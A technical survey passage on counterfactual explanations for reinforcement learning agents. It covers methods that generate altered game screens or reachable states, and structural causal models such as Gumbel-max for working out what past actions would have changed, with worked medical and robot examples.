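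For some agents, no prediction can pass the test. The policy network in the water-tank experiment, for example, turns measurements directly into voltages without calculating or comparing outcomes. Predicted outcomes may still help explain why training favoured a certain voltage.

Explanations based on a simulator and a user's concepts reveal even less about the agent's reasons. In an early version of their paper, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the plan is optimal and say they don't aim to explain how the algorithm found it. The explanation that a skull blocks the way, for example, would be the same whether the plan came from a planner, a neural network or a guess.

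A justification is often enough. A plant operator deciding whether to override a pump needs to know what will happen to the water levels, and a good simulator can predict that regardless of what the policy has learned. An engineer who suspects a training fault also needs the agent's own estimates. For the robot that changed buildings, comparing the learned slip cost of 6 with the simulated cost of 2 would show the engineer which estimate is out of date.

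## Finding a state in which the agent would act differently

The most direct way to transfer counterfactual explanation from supervised learning is to replace the label with an action. Given a state s in which the agent takes action a, the explainer looks for a counterfactual state s′, which is similar to s but in which the agent would take another action a′. For the delivery robot, trying a few values of the slip risk is enough to find such a state.

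Trying values is hopeless for an agent that plays a video game from screen images. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) studied agents that receive four grey images of 80 × 80 pixels at a time, or 25,600 numbers. Changes to those numbers that are too small for a person to see can change the action, as with adversarial perturbations of image classifiers. When Olson and colleagues tried an existing method that alters pixels directly, the new images were either identical to the originals or covered in "snow". Researchers have therefore trained networks to generate whole images. Counterfactual states are still rarely used. Of the 54 works on explaining actions in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, only five use them.

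### Generating an altered game screen

Olson and colleagues start with a trained agent whose policy is a neural network, and they divide that network in two. The larger part, A, turns the screen s into a list of 256 numbers, z. The last layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action. They then record 25 million steps of play and train several more networks, which work as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A generator rebuilds the screen from these 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
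2. The generator could ignore the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers may already hold everything it needs. To prevent this, a discriminator learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and training penalises the encoder whenever that prediction is confident. The encoder learns to leave out whatever affects the choice of action, so the generator has to get it from the probabilities.
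3. To ask for action a′, the explainer needs a new set of probabilities. Simply setting a′ to 100% produces poor images, because the agent rarely has such probabilities in real play. Another pair of networks, a Wasserstein autoencoder, therefore compresses z into a point w in a space where points between real examples also tend to be realistic.
4. Starting from the actual state's point w₀, gradient descent minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(w)), where p(w) is the probability of a′ at the point w. The first term keeps w close to w₀, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable.
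5. The generator combines the new action probabilities with the original 16 numbers and draws the counterfactual state.

The method needs access to the network's internals because it reads z and calculates gradients through π. It can't explain an agent available only as a program that takes in screens and returns moves.

Some of the results are easy to interpret. In one *Space Invaders* example, the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if one enemy were removed. Olson and colleagues also trained a *Space Invaders* agent that couldn't see its own ship. The ship stayed where it was in all the counterfactual states they generated for this agent, which is a good clue to the flaw.

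However, step 4 checks the probability of a′ only at the point w, and no step checks the finished image, so the agent may choose an action other than a′ when given that image. The generator can also draw impossible scenes. For the submarine game *Seaquest*, it once drew two submarines, although the training images never contained more than one. The survey shows a *Ms Pac-Man* screen on which the agent would supposedly move left, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the screen.

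The amount of change also depends partly on the weight of the penalty in step 2. The changes are almost invisible when the weight is low and distort the screen when it is high. Olson and colleagues doubled their usual weight for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see. So although they define a counterfactual state as a minimal change, the size of the change doesn't reliably show how close the agent was to acting differently.

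### Translating a state from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as image translation. Existing networks can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Similarly, the states in which an agent goes left can form one domain, and the states in which it goes right can form another. To find a state in which an agent that went left would have gone right, the method translates the original state from the "left" domain to the "right" one.

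It uses StarGAN, an existing design for translating between several domains. The generator G takes a state and a target action and draws a new state. The discriminator learns from recorded play to distinguish real states from generated ones and to predict which action the agent takes in each. Training rewards the generator for states that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the target action. The generator also translates each new state back to the original action, and training penalises any difference from the original state:

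|s − G(G(s, a′), a)|

This discourages the generator from losing details that have nothing to do with the action.

Training uses only recorded states and actions, so the method is model-agnostic in the strict sense. The quality of the record matters because a good agent repeats similar games and uses some actions much more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time so it would visit more states. They then removed the random moves and any duplicates, and balanced the number of states for each action. Validity is the share of generated states in which the agent takes the target action. For one *Pac-Man* agent, it fell from 59% to 45% when this preparation was skipped.

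They compared their method with the earlier one on three *Pac-Man* agents with different rewards and on the two *Space Invaders* agents that Olson and colleagues had trained.

| Agent | Validity: Olson and colleagues | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixel values: Olson and colleagues | Unchanged pixel values: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man*, standard reward | 28% | 59% | 33% | 73% |
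| *Pac-Man*, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% | 32% | 70% |
| *Pac-Man*, rewarded for survival | 20% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
| *Space Invaders*, normal | 18% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| *Space Invaders*, blind to its ship | 17% | 53% | 94% | 96% |

The earlier method's validity is close to chance. The *Pac-Man* agents have five actions and the *Space Invaders* agents six, so an action picked at random would match the target 20% or 17% of the time. GANterfactual-RL's validity is two to four times higher. It also takes about a hundredth of a second per state, because it needs no gradient descent after training.

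Even so, it fails to produce the target action in 30–54% of cases. A likely reason is that the generator learns from the discriminator's imitation of the agent, which may be wrong, rather than from the agent itself. An explainer can catch these failures by running the agent on each new state and discarding those where it doesn't take the target action, but this leaves the user's question unanswered.

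The images from the earlier method still helped people identify the agent that couldn't see its ship. Huber and colleagues suggest this is because the method doesn't change anything the agent ignores. If the ship never moves, that suggests the agent can't see it, even if the image doesn't produce the target action. But someone who wants to know what would make the agent turn right needs a state in which it does.

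Both methods generate only the current screen, but the agents also receive the three previous ones, which show how objects are moving. To test a generated screen, Huber and colleagues repeat it four times, so the agent sees a game with no motion. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) object that this can mislead the agent and make the validity figures unreliable. Their generator produces all four screens. It also uses a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the agent, and training penalises changes elsewhere. They report better validity, proximity and sparsity than both earlier methods in simulated driving and Atari games.

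This improvement again requires access to the network, because the saliency map is calculated from its weights. Samadi and colleagues therefore call the agent a "grey box". Saliency maps can also be wrong. Olson and colleagues cite research in which some techniques produced the same map after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones.

### Similar but out of reach

These generators measure similarity by comparing pixels or a network's internal values. In their survey of counterfactuals for reinforcement learning, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this isn't enough when actions form a sequence. Two states can have almost the same features and still be many actions apart, or have no path between them.

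Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a chess program whose user asks in what position moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. They generated an answer with FACE, a method from supervised learning that links similar cases in the data and looks for a short path through them. The resulting position looks very much like the original, but no series of legal moves leads from one to the other.

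Chess pawns never move backwards, so players can never reach a new position that differs from the original only in having one pawn a square further back. The path that FACE finds doesn't help, because a step between two similar positions in the data may not be a legal move.

A state that is easy to reach can also look very different from the current one. A robot may need only a few actions to take a lift to another floor, but almost everything its camera sees will change. A method that looks for similar images would reject the new state as too distant.

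### Searching through permitted actions

In response, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, propose starting from the actual state and searching through the actions that the environment permits. Every state found this way comes with a path to it. For a sequence of actions A that leads from state x to a counterfactual state, they define three scores:

- Reachability: R = the number of actions in A, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
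- Fidelity: F = 1 − the probability that the agent would choose all the actions in A.
- Stochastic certainty: S = 1 − the probability that the agent takes the target action a′ after the sequence A.

The total is L = αR + βF + γS, where α, β and γ are weights. Lower scores are better, despite the names, so a fidelity of 0 means that the agent would certainly follow the path.

RACCER measures fidelity because a path can be short but untypical of the agent. In one example, an agent must pick up a red or a blue key before opening a door. The explanation "it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is misleading if the agent prefers the blue one. RACCER estimates the probability of each action by applying the softmax function to the agent's Q-values, dividing e^Q for that action by the sum of e^Q over all available actions.

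Suppose the delivery robot's long route begins with several steps west, and a user asks why the robot didn't go west. RACCER can find a state two steps along that route, where the robot would continue west because carrying on costs 7 and going back costs 8. If the robot has two options at each point, the calculation is:

- The first step west has a Q-value of −8, against −6 for the short route, which gives it a probability of 12%.
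- The second step west has a Q-value of −8, against −7 for turning back, which gives it a probability of 27%.
- The probability of both steps is about 3%, so F = 0.97.
- With a limit of 20 actions, R = 2/20 = 0.1.
- Nothing on the long route depends on chance, so S = 0.

With equal weights of 1, the total is 1.07. The fidelity score depends on the units of reward as well as the agent's behaviour. If an engineer multiplied every cost by ten, the robot would make the same choices, but the probability of the first step west would fall from 12% to about two in a billion.

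RACCER's fidelity score needs the agent's Q-values as well as its inputs and outputs, although Gajcin and Dusparic describe the method as fully model-agnostic. RACCER also needs to run the environment.

The search builds a tree with the actual state at its root. In each round it moves down the tree, choosing at each state n the action with the highest value of

Q̂(n, a) + C√(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

Here Q̂ is the average score of the states that followed action a, N(n) is the number of visits to n, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from n. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly. When the search reaches a leaf of the tree, it tries every available action and adds the resulting states. If an action can have several results, the search samples them. It estimates S by repeating the whole path ten times and counting how often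 the agent then takes a′. After 300 rounds, it discards the states in which the agent doesn't take a′ and returns the best remaining one.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small environments. In one, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid has to shoot a dragon, but trees and walls that can grow back may block its shot. In the other, an agent crosses a frozen lake where its moves sometimes fail.

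| | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that received an answer | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid states | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |

RACCER has perfect validity because it discards invalid states, but this leaves some questions unanswered. In the dragon game, it found no state for 123 of 500 questions. Gajcin and Dusparic judged that in 80 of those cases, a well-trained agent would never take the target action. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to go left. They judged the same of 72 of the 77 unanswered questions on the lake. It would be useful to tell users that the agent would never take the action from the current state, but an empty result doesn't show whether this is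 the reason or the search missed a state.

The comparison somewhat favours RACCER. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, which Gajcin and Dusparic suggest is one reason for its poor results on small grids. RACCER's paths are also less typical of the agent than intended. Its fidelity scores of 0.79 and 0.60 mean that, on average, the agent would follow the paths only 21% and 40% of the time.

Another test used agents trained for only a tenth of the usual time. On the lake, GANterfactual-RL's validity fell to 20%, and RACCER found answers to only 44% of the questions. Gajcin and Dusparic had expected GANterfactual-RL to perform poorly because an undertrained agent's choices are partly random, which makes the domains hard to separate.

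### A comparison on bike sharing

In 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compared the methods on a more realistic problem, a simulated bike-sharing system based on New York's. At each step the agent chooses how many bikes to move, up to ten, and which of five stations to move them from and to. A state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. The agent receives a large penalty for each bike a station is short and a tiny one for each bike moved.

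The paper introduces EARL, a software library that contains GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER and two new variants. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm combines and alters a population of 100 action sequences over 24 generations, favouring those with the best trade-offs between the three scores. RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm but changes the agent's past actions. GANterfactual-RL also had to be adapted to work on lists of features instead of images.

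They explained 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value.

| Method | Training time | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | 0.0007 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

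The number of questions determines which method is faster overall. In sixteen hours, the original RACCER can produce about 300 explanations and RACCER-Advance about 1,650. GANterfactual-RL saves time beyond those numbers, but only until engineers retrain the agent, because its generator has learned the behaviour of one particular policy. Even the 35 seconds RACCER-Advance takes per explanation is slow for an operator waiting for an answer.

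The plausibility test checks only that no station holds more bikes than it has room for, lends more than its capacity, or has a shortage as large as its capacity. A state in which every station is full could pass, even if the system doesn't own that many bikes. The 82% for GANterfactual-RL may therefore be too high. The RACCER variants score 100% because their states come from the simulator, so those states are only as realistic as the simulator.

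All four methods found an answer for 99% of the states, a much better result than RACCER's in the small environments. But the question was easier, because the agent has about 250 possible actions and the researchers accepted any state in which it chose a different one. A state in which it moved six bikes instead of seven would count, though few users would ask about that difference.

The answers are also hard to read. Even the original RACCER changes about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL changes about 26. A user who sees so many differences can't tell which caused the agent to act differently. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

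The researchers had to add a way to reset the bike-sharing environment to chosen states before they could use the RACCER methods, because the search must try different actions from the same state. A simulator that can only start a new day and run forward wouldn't be enough.

### What an unreachable state can teach

A counterfactual state that people can't reach may still help them understand the agent, even though it isn't useful as advice on what to do next. Gajcin and Dusparic's survey is therefore too strong in concluding that such a state is not useful to them. For the delivery robot, RACCER's answer is that the robot would go west if it were already two steps along the long route. This is reachable and certain, but it leaves out the wet floor. Saying that the robot would go west if the slip risk exceeded 25% explains the choice much better, although nothing the robot does can make the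 floor wetter.

Huber and colleagues give a similar example from *Pac-Man*. An agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and a user can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path. Pac-Man can't simply make the ghost vanish, but removing it from the image lets the user tell the two explanations apart, as in a controlled experiment where only one thing changes.

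Recorded states often make poor counterfactuals because they differ from the original in too many ways. Olson and colleagues also searched 25 million recorded screens for counterfactual states, choosing the one whose internal representation z was closest to the original's. These screens were realistic, but many enemies could have appeared or disappeared, and people learned less from them than from the imperfect generated screens.

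An impossible state is less informative because the agent has had no reason to learn sensible behaviour there. If the *Seaquest* agent turns around on a screen with two submarines, it may be reacting to the second submarine in a way that never matters in real play. That could interest an engineer testing how the network handles strange inputs, but it does little to explain why the agent acts as it does in the game.

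To help explain how an agent behaves, a counterfactual state should resemble those the agent has learned to handle, but it need not be reachable from the present one. For example, a chess position with a pawn one square further back is useless as advice to a player in the current game, because pawns can't move backward. But the position can occur in other games, and the program may have played many like it, so its choice there is good evidence of how it chooses moves.

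Reachability also depends on who is acting. RACCER counts only the agent's actions and the environment's responses, but a person may be able to change things that the agent can't. *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020) studies a robot arm that moves from object to object and stops if the next one is too far away. A trained network generates the smallest realistic change to the camera image that would let the arm reach its target, and someone else then has to make that change in the scene.

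*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse, predicts the state that came before an action. When a user suggests an action, the world model predicts its result, and the reverse model then generates a state from which the agent would have taken that action. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot won't pick up a pallet because of its colour. A search through the robot's own actions would never find this explanation, because the robot can't repaint the pallet, but a worker can bring one of the right colour.

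## Working out what would have happened after different past actions

A counterfactual state shows a situation in which an agent would act differently, but after a bad outcome people usually want to know whether different actions would have prevented it. A counterfactual trajectory answers this by showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same chance events. This is hard to work out because people normally see only the results of the chance events.

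### Why transition probabilities don't settle the question

Suppose treatment a helps a patient with probability 0.5 and treatment b with probability 0.8. A doctor gave a patient treatment a, and the patient did not recover. The probability that b would have helped this patient may differ from 0.8, because that figure is for a patient we know nothing about, and we may learn something about this one from the failure of a.

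Imagine 100 such patients, and assume that hidden factors determine how each would respond to each treatment. Treatment a would help 50 of them and b would help 80. These add up to 130, but there are only 100 patients, so at least 30 would respond to both. At most 50 would, because a would help only 50.

| Patients out of 100 | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both treatments would help | 50 | 30 |
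| Only a would help | 0 | 20 |
| Only b would help | 30 | 50 |
| Neither would help | 20 | 0 |

Our patient is one of the 50 whom a would not help. With the largest overlap, b would help 30 of those 50, a probability of 0.6. With the smallest, it would help all 50, a probability of 1. Any value in between is also possible, and if the responses to the two treatments are independent, it is 0.8. In general, if the treatments help with probabilities p_a and p_b, the answer lies between

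max(0, (p_b − p_a)/(1 − p_a)) and min(1, p_b/(1 − p_a))

The largest overlap would fit a drug b that is a stronger version of a, and the smallest would fit one that works mainly where a fails. No clinical trial, however large, can distinguish these cases, because each patient receives only one of the treatments at a given moment. The trial measures the totals of 50 and 80 but not the overlap. The transition function of a Markov decision process contains only such totals.

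The gap can matter a great deal in medical malpractice cases, where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have occurred without the breach of care (Oberst and Sontag, 2019, *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*). If b helped with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the bounds would be 0.4 and 1, so the same records would be consistent with both "probably not" and "certainly".

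### Abduction, intervention and prediction

A structural causal model adds the missing information. It gives the next state as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

where the noise uₜ stands for every chance influence at that step. Once the noise is fixed, f leaves nothing to chance. Computing a counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from what happened which values of the noise are possible, and how probable each one is.
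2. Intervention: replace the action that was taken with the alternative.
3. Prediction: calculate the result from the equations, using the inferred noise.

For the patient, let u be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose that treatment a helps when u is below 0.5 and b helps when u is below 0.8. Since a failed, u must be between 0.5 and 1. Treatment b would have helped if u is between 0.5 and 0.8, which covers 0.3 of that 0.5 range, so the probability of recovery under b is 0.6. Suppose instead that b helps when u is above 0.2. It still helps 80% of all patients, but it would have helped for every u between 0.5 and 1, so the probability is 1. If we skipped abduction, both models would give 0.8, the ordinary prediction for a new patient.

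Oberst and Sontag describe the same problem with four possible next states. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Each state occupies a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. State 2 occurred, so the noise fell in its stretch, between 0.25 and 0.5. The alternative action would have led to state 3 if the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to state 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The first answer is strange because state 3 replaces state 2 even though the alternative makes state 3 less probable and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

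### The Gumbel-max model

When there are only two outcomes, epidemiologists often assume monotonicity: if b is better than a on average, then b helps everyone whom a helps. This gives the largest overlap, and so 0.6. Oberst and Sontag knew of no equivalent for three or more outcomes, so they proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the actual action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If i occurred, then outcome j cannot replace it when

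p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ

The outcome changes to j only if the alternative action makes j more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. In the four-state example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the condition rules out a change to state 3 but allows one to state 4.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It chooses the next state by

sₜ₊₁ = the state s with the highest value of log P(s | sₜ, aₜ) + Uₛ

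Each possible state has its own noise Uₛ, drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly its original probability. For a counterfactual, the noise stays the same and only the log probabilities change. The selected state had the highest score, so another state can replace it only if that state's log probability rises relative to the selected state's, a property called counterfactual stability.

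For the patient on treatment a, recovery and failure have the same log probability, so failure occurred because its noise was higher. Under b, the log probability of recovery exceeds that of failure by log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, so failure would still occur if its noise exceeded that of recovery by more than log 4. The difference between two Gumbel variables is above 0 with probability 0.5 and above log 4 with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Treatment a therefore fails for 50% of patients, made up of 20% for whom b would also have failed and 30% whom b would have helped. The probability that b would have helped this patient is again 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

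This is the lowest value the probabilities allow. It follows from the form of the model, not from evidence about how the two treatments work. With more than two outcomes, the calculation is usually not this short. Instead, a program draws many sets of noise values, keeps those that reproduce what happened, and counts how often each state results from the alternative action.

Oberst and Sontag wanted to check treatment policies produced by reinforcement learning before anyone used them on patients. Their program finds past patients for whom the new policy would have led to a very different outcome, and doctors can then review those patients' records. They showed on simulated sepsis patients that this review can expose dangerous assumptions in a policy even when its estimated average performance looks good.

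The averages are the same whichever causal model we choose, so a model can predict them perfectly and still be badly wrong about individuals. With the largest overlap, b would have helped all the patients who recovered on a and 60% of those who did not, or 80% overall. With the smallest, it would have helped 60% of the first group and all of the second, which is also 80%.

### The best sequence with at most k changes

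Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the Gumbel-max model to find better sequences of past actions. For a given episode, they consider sequences that differ from the actual one in at most k actions and look for the one with the highest expected total reward under the counterfactual probabilities. The limit on changes has the same purpose as proximity and sparsity in explanations of a single prediction.

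Their method is a dynamic programme, which solves the last step first and works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still available. Then

h(s, r, c) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c′)]

The sum is over possible next states s′, and P_τ is the counterfactual transition probability at that step, given the observed episode τ. The remaining budget c′ is c if a is the action taken in τ at that step, and c − 1 otherwise. When c is 0, only the action taken in τ is available.

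Suppose a doctor gave a patient treatment a in each of three weeks, and the patient stayed ill. The reward is 1 for every week that the patient starts in good health, and a recovery lasts. Repeating a in any week would have failed again, while treatment b would have worked with probability 0.6. If only one treatment can be changed, changing it in week 1 gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and changing it in week 2 gives 0.6. A second change would help only if the first failed, and would raise the total to 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. The best changes therefore form a policy that depends on how the alternative history unfolds. Each possible history gives its own sequence of changes, which serves as its own explanation.

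This calculation still gives the patient a 60% chance in week 2 after b fails in week 1, because the model draws independent noise at every step. If a lasting trait of the patient caused the failure, b would probably fail again. An engineer could add the trait to the state, but only if someone had measured it.

For n states, m actions, T steps and k permitted changes, the running time grows in proportion to n²mTk, because the programme tries each action and sums over each next state for every step, budget and state. With 20 states and 10 actions over 20 steps, that is 80,000 basic operations for each permitted change, which a computer does almost instantly. Estimating the counterfactual probabilities for one such episode took much longer, an average of 62 seconds. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that in very unpredictable environments the number of different explanations rises quickly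 with k, so they recommend keeping k low.

They then applied the method to data from 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. Each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's depression, scored on five levels from a questionnaire, and the action was the session's theme, one of 11. Changing up to three of a patient's session themes made the expected outcome more than 3% better than the actual one for only a fifth of the patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in hindsight.

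That conclusion depends heavily on the model. Its estimates for 55 combinations of severity and theme came from at most 1,460 sessions, or at most about 27 per combination on average. A therapist also knows far more about a patient than one severity score, and may choose a theme for reasons that affect recovery. The method assumes there are no such hidden reasons. The small predicted gains could mean that the therapists chose well, or that the model is too coarse to detect what better choices would have achieved.

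For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes were concentrated at three points in the treatment, the first when the patient's depression began to worsen after an earlier improvement. The method mostly replaced work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to become more active. A psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because work on thought patterns is very difficult when symptoms are severe. Her reason applies to severely depressed patients in general, so it supports the advice more than the claim about what would have happened to this patient.

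### Continuous states

Blood pressure and many other medical measurements vary continuously. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) handles them with bijective causal models, in which a state, an action and the next state together determine a single value of the noise. Suppose a model predicts a blood pressure of 100 after the actual dose and 110 after a higher one, and the noise is added to the prediction. If the patient's blood pressure was 94, the noise was −6, and the higher dose would have led to 104. Because abduction gives a single value for the noise, the counterfactual is certain within the model.

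That certainty still depends on the choice of model. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a proof that, when the noise has several dimensions, bijective models can fit the same data perfectly but give different counterfactuals. They therefore use a narrower class of models in their experiments, in which each feature of the state has its own noise. They prove that any two models in this class with the same transition probabilities give the same counterfactuals, but the proof doesn't establish that a model in this class correctly describes a real patient.

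Finding the best sequence is also harder when states are continuous. The dynamic programme saves work with discrete states because many action sequences lead to the same state, which it evaluates only once. It loses this saving with continuous states because different sequences almost never reach exactly the same one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. They use A* search, which explores the most promising sequences first. It is guaranteed to find the best sequence if similar states develop similarly under the same action and noise, and they report that it was very efficient on real critical care data.

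### When the observed episode stops mattering

In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to the k-change method. One is that the alternative history may lead to states in which repeating the original action makes no sense. A doctor who saw the patient recover in week 2 would not keep prescribing the same drug, but the method keeps the original prescription unless it uses one of its allowed changes to alter it.

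They consider the other objection more important. In the Gumbel-max model, the observed step gives information only about the states that could have followed it. If the alternative situation can lead only to other states, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as the ordinary transition probabilities, so the answer is a general prediction that doesn't depend on what happened in this episode.

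The earlier delivery robot example shows how arbitrary this can be. The robot slipped on the left of the wet patch but could have crossed on the right, where the risk was also 10%. If the state records which side the robot is on, crossing on the right can't lead to any of the same states as crossing on the left, and the Gumbel-max model gives a 10% chance that the robot would have slipped on the right. If the state records only whether the robot slipped, the probabilities are the same on both sides, and the model gives a 100% chance. An engineer may choose between these descriptions for convenience, without realising that the choice determines the counterfactual.

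Kazemi and colleagues respond by restricting the alternative histories. They count a step of an alternative history as influenced by the observed episode if at least one next state is possible in both. Their algorithm removes actions that could lead to a state with no influenced step available within a chosen number of steps, then searches what remains. For simulated sepsis patients, requiring influence within three steps also cut the number of states from 6,996 to 14.

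In a 4 × 4 grid world, the observed agent fell into a dangerous state early. No alternative did better under a limit of six steps or fewer, but with a limit of seven the agent could reach the goal and get the highest possible value. For sepsis, a limit of three steps was enough to improve a poor but nonfatal outcome as much as possible. Preventing a death required a much higher limit because the first few treatments had to change.

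A third experiment suggests a drawback of the influence requirement. One person in a small population is infected, and the observed policy does nothing for seven steps. The best alternative is to vaccinate that person immediately, which ends the epidemic, but the algorithm can recommend this only when the requirement is switched off. Someone reviewing the epidemic would surely want to know about this option, even if the advice does not depend on the chance events of that outbreak. It would be better to give such advice and label it as a general prediction.

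### Bounds instead of an assumed causal model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any causal model compatible with the transition probabilities could give, which avoids having to choose one model.

Each of the four rows in the treatment table is a complete rule for how a patient responds to both treatments, and the bounds come from finding the most extreme numbers that still add up to 50 and 80. In a Markov decision process, the corresponding rule gives a next state for every combination of state and action. With the 5 states and 11 actions of the therapy data, there are 5⁵⁵ such rules (about 3 × 10³⁸), far too many to list. But Lally and colleagues prove that the bounds reduce to short formulas that use only the probabilities for the observed step and the alternative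 one.

For the patient, the formulas give 0.6 to 1, as before. For the robot on the right-hand side of the wet patch, they give 0 to 1 when the state records which side it is on, so the Gumbel-max model's 10% is only one possible value. The meaning of "influence" also depends on the model, because an observed slip carries no information about the other side in the Gumbel-max model but does in other models that fit the same probabilities, such as one with a faulty wheel.

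Bounds of 0 to 1 are correct but uninformative, and the uncertainty from wide bounds compounds over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, applied to the outcome that occurred. The second, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, compares an outcome's counterfactual probability with its ordinary probability in the alternative world. The counterfactual probability cannot be lower for the outcome that occurred, or higher for an outcome that was possible but did not occur. The patient could have recovered on a but did not, so the probability of recovery on b cannot exceed 0.8. The bounds become 0.6 and 0.8.

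Monotonicity rules out the case in which b works mainly where a fails, but doctors sometimes keep a second drug for that reason. Lally and colleagues let an expert drop either assumption when it doesn't fit. For the robot, neither assumption helps when the possible next states don't overlap.

After finding the bounds, they look for the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable probabilities within those bounds. They compared it with the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max model, using 100 observed episodes for each of five test problems. The table also gives the average width of the bounds under both assumptions and the time taken to calculate the counterfactual probabilities.

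| Problem | Worst case: robust policy | Worst case: Gumbel-max policy | Width of bounds | Time: bounds | Time: Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reliable moves | 346 | 304 | 0.08 | 0.3 s | 56 s |
| Grid, unreliable moves | −81 | −230 | 0.55 | 0.3 s | 55 s |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.14 | 688 s | 2,940 s |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.4 s | 100 s |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 0.18 | 7 s | 74 s |

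The robust policy was certain to score higher, because it maximises the quantity that the comparison measures. The comparison is useful because it shows how much the Gumbel-max policy can lose if its causal model is wrong, and for sepsis that loss is large. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes does better on average, as it did for a sepsis patient who had died. The robust policy is also cautious. On the grid with unreliable moves, it kept to the observed actions whenever it could not guarantee an improvement. The resulting explanation, that no other actions would certainly have helped, may be true but disappointing.

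Lally and colleagues also found that their bounds, averaged over many episodes, contained the true average return of a different policy, and that the Gumbel-max estimate was close to that return. This confirms that the calculations are right, but not which causal model is right for an individual episode, because every compatible model gives the same average.

### Allowing for estimation error

These bounds require exact transition probabilities, but in practice the probabilities are estimated from data, as in the therapy study. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore extends the formulas to probabilities known only within an interval.

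Suppose a trial shows only that a helps with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and b with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The counterfactual probability is lowest when a's probability is 0.6 and b's is 0.7, which gives (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. With both assumptions, the highest is 0.9. An error of up to 0.1 either way in each probability therefore widens the range from 0.6–0.8 to 0.25–0.9.

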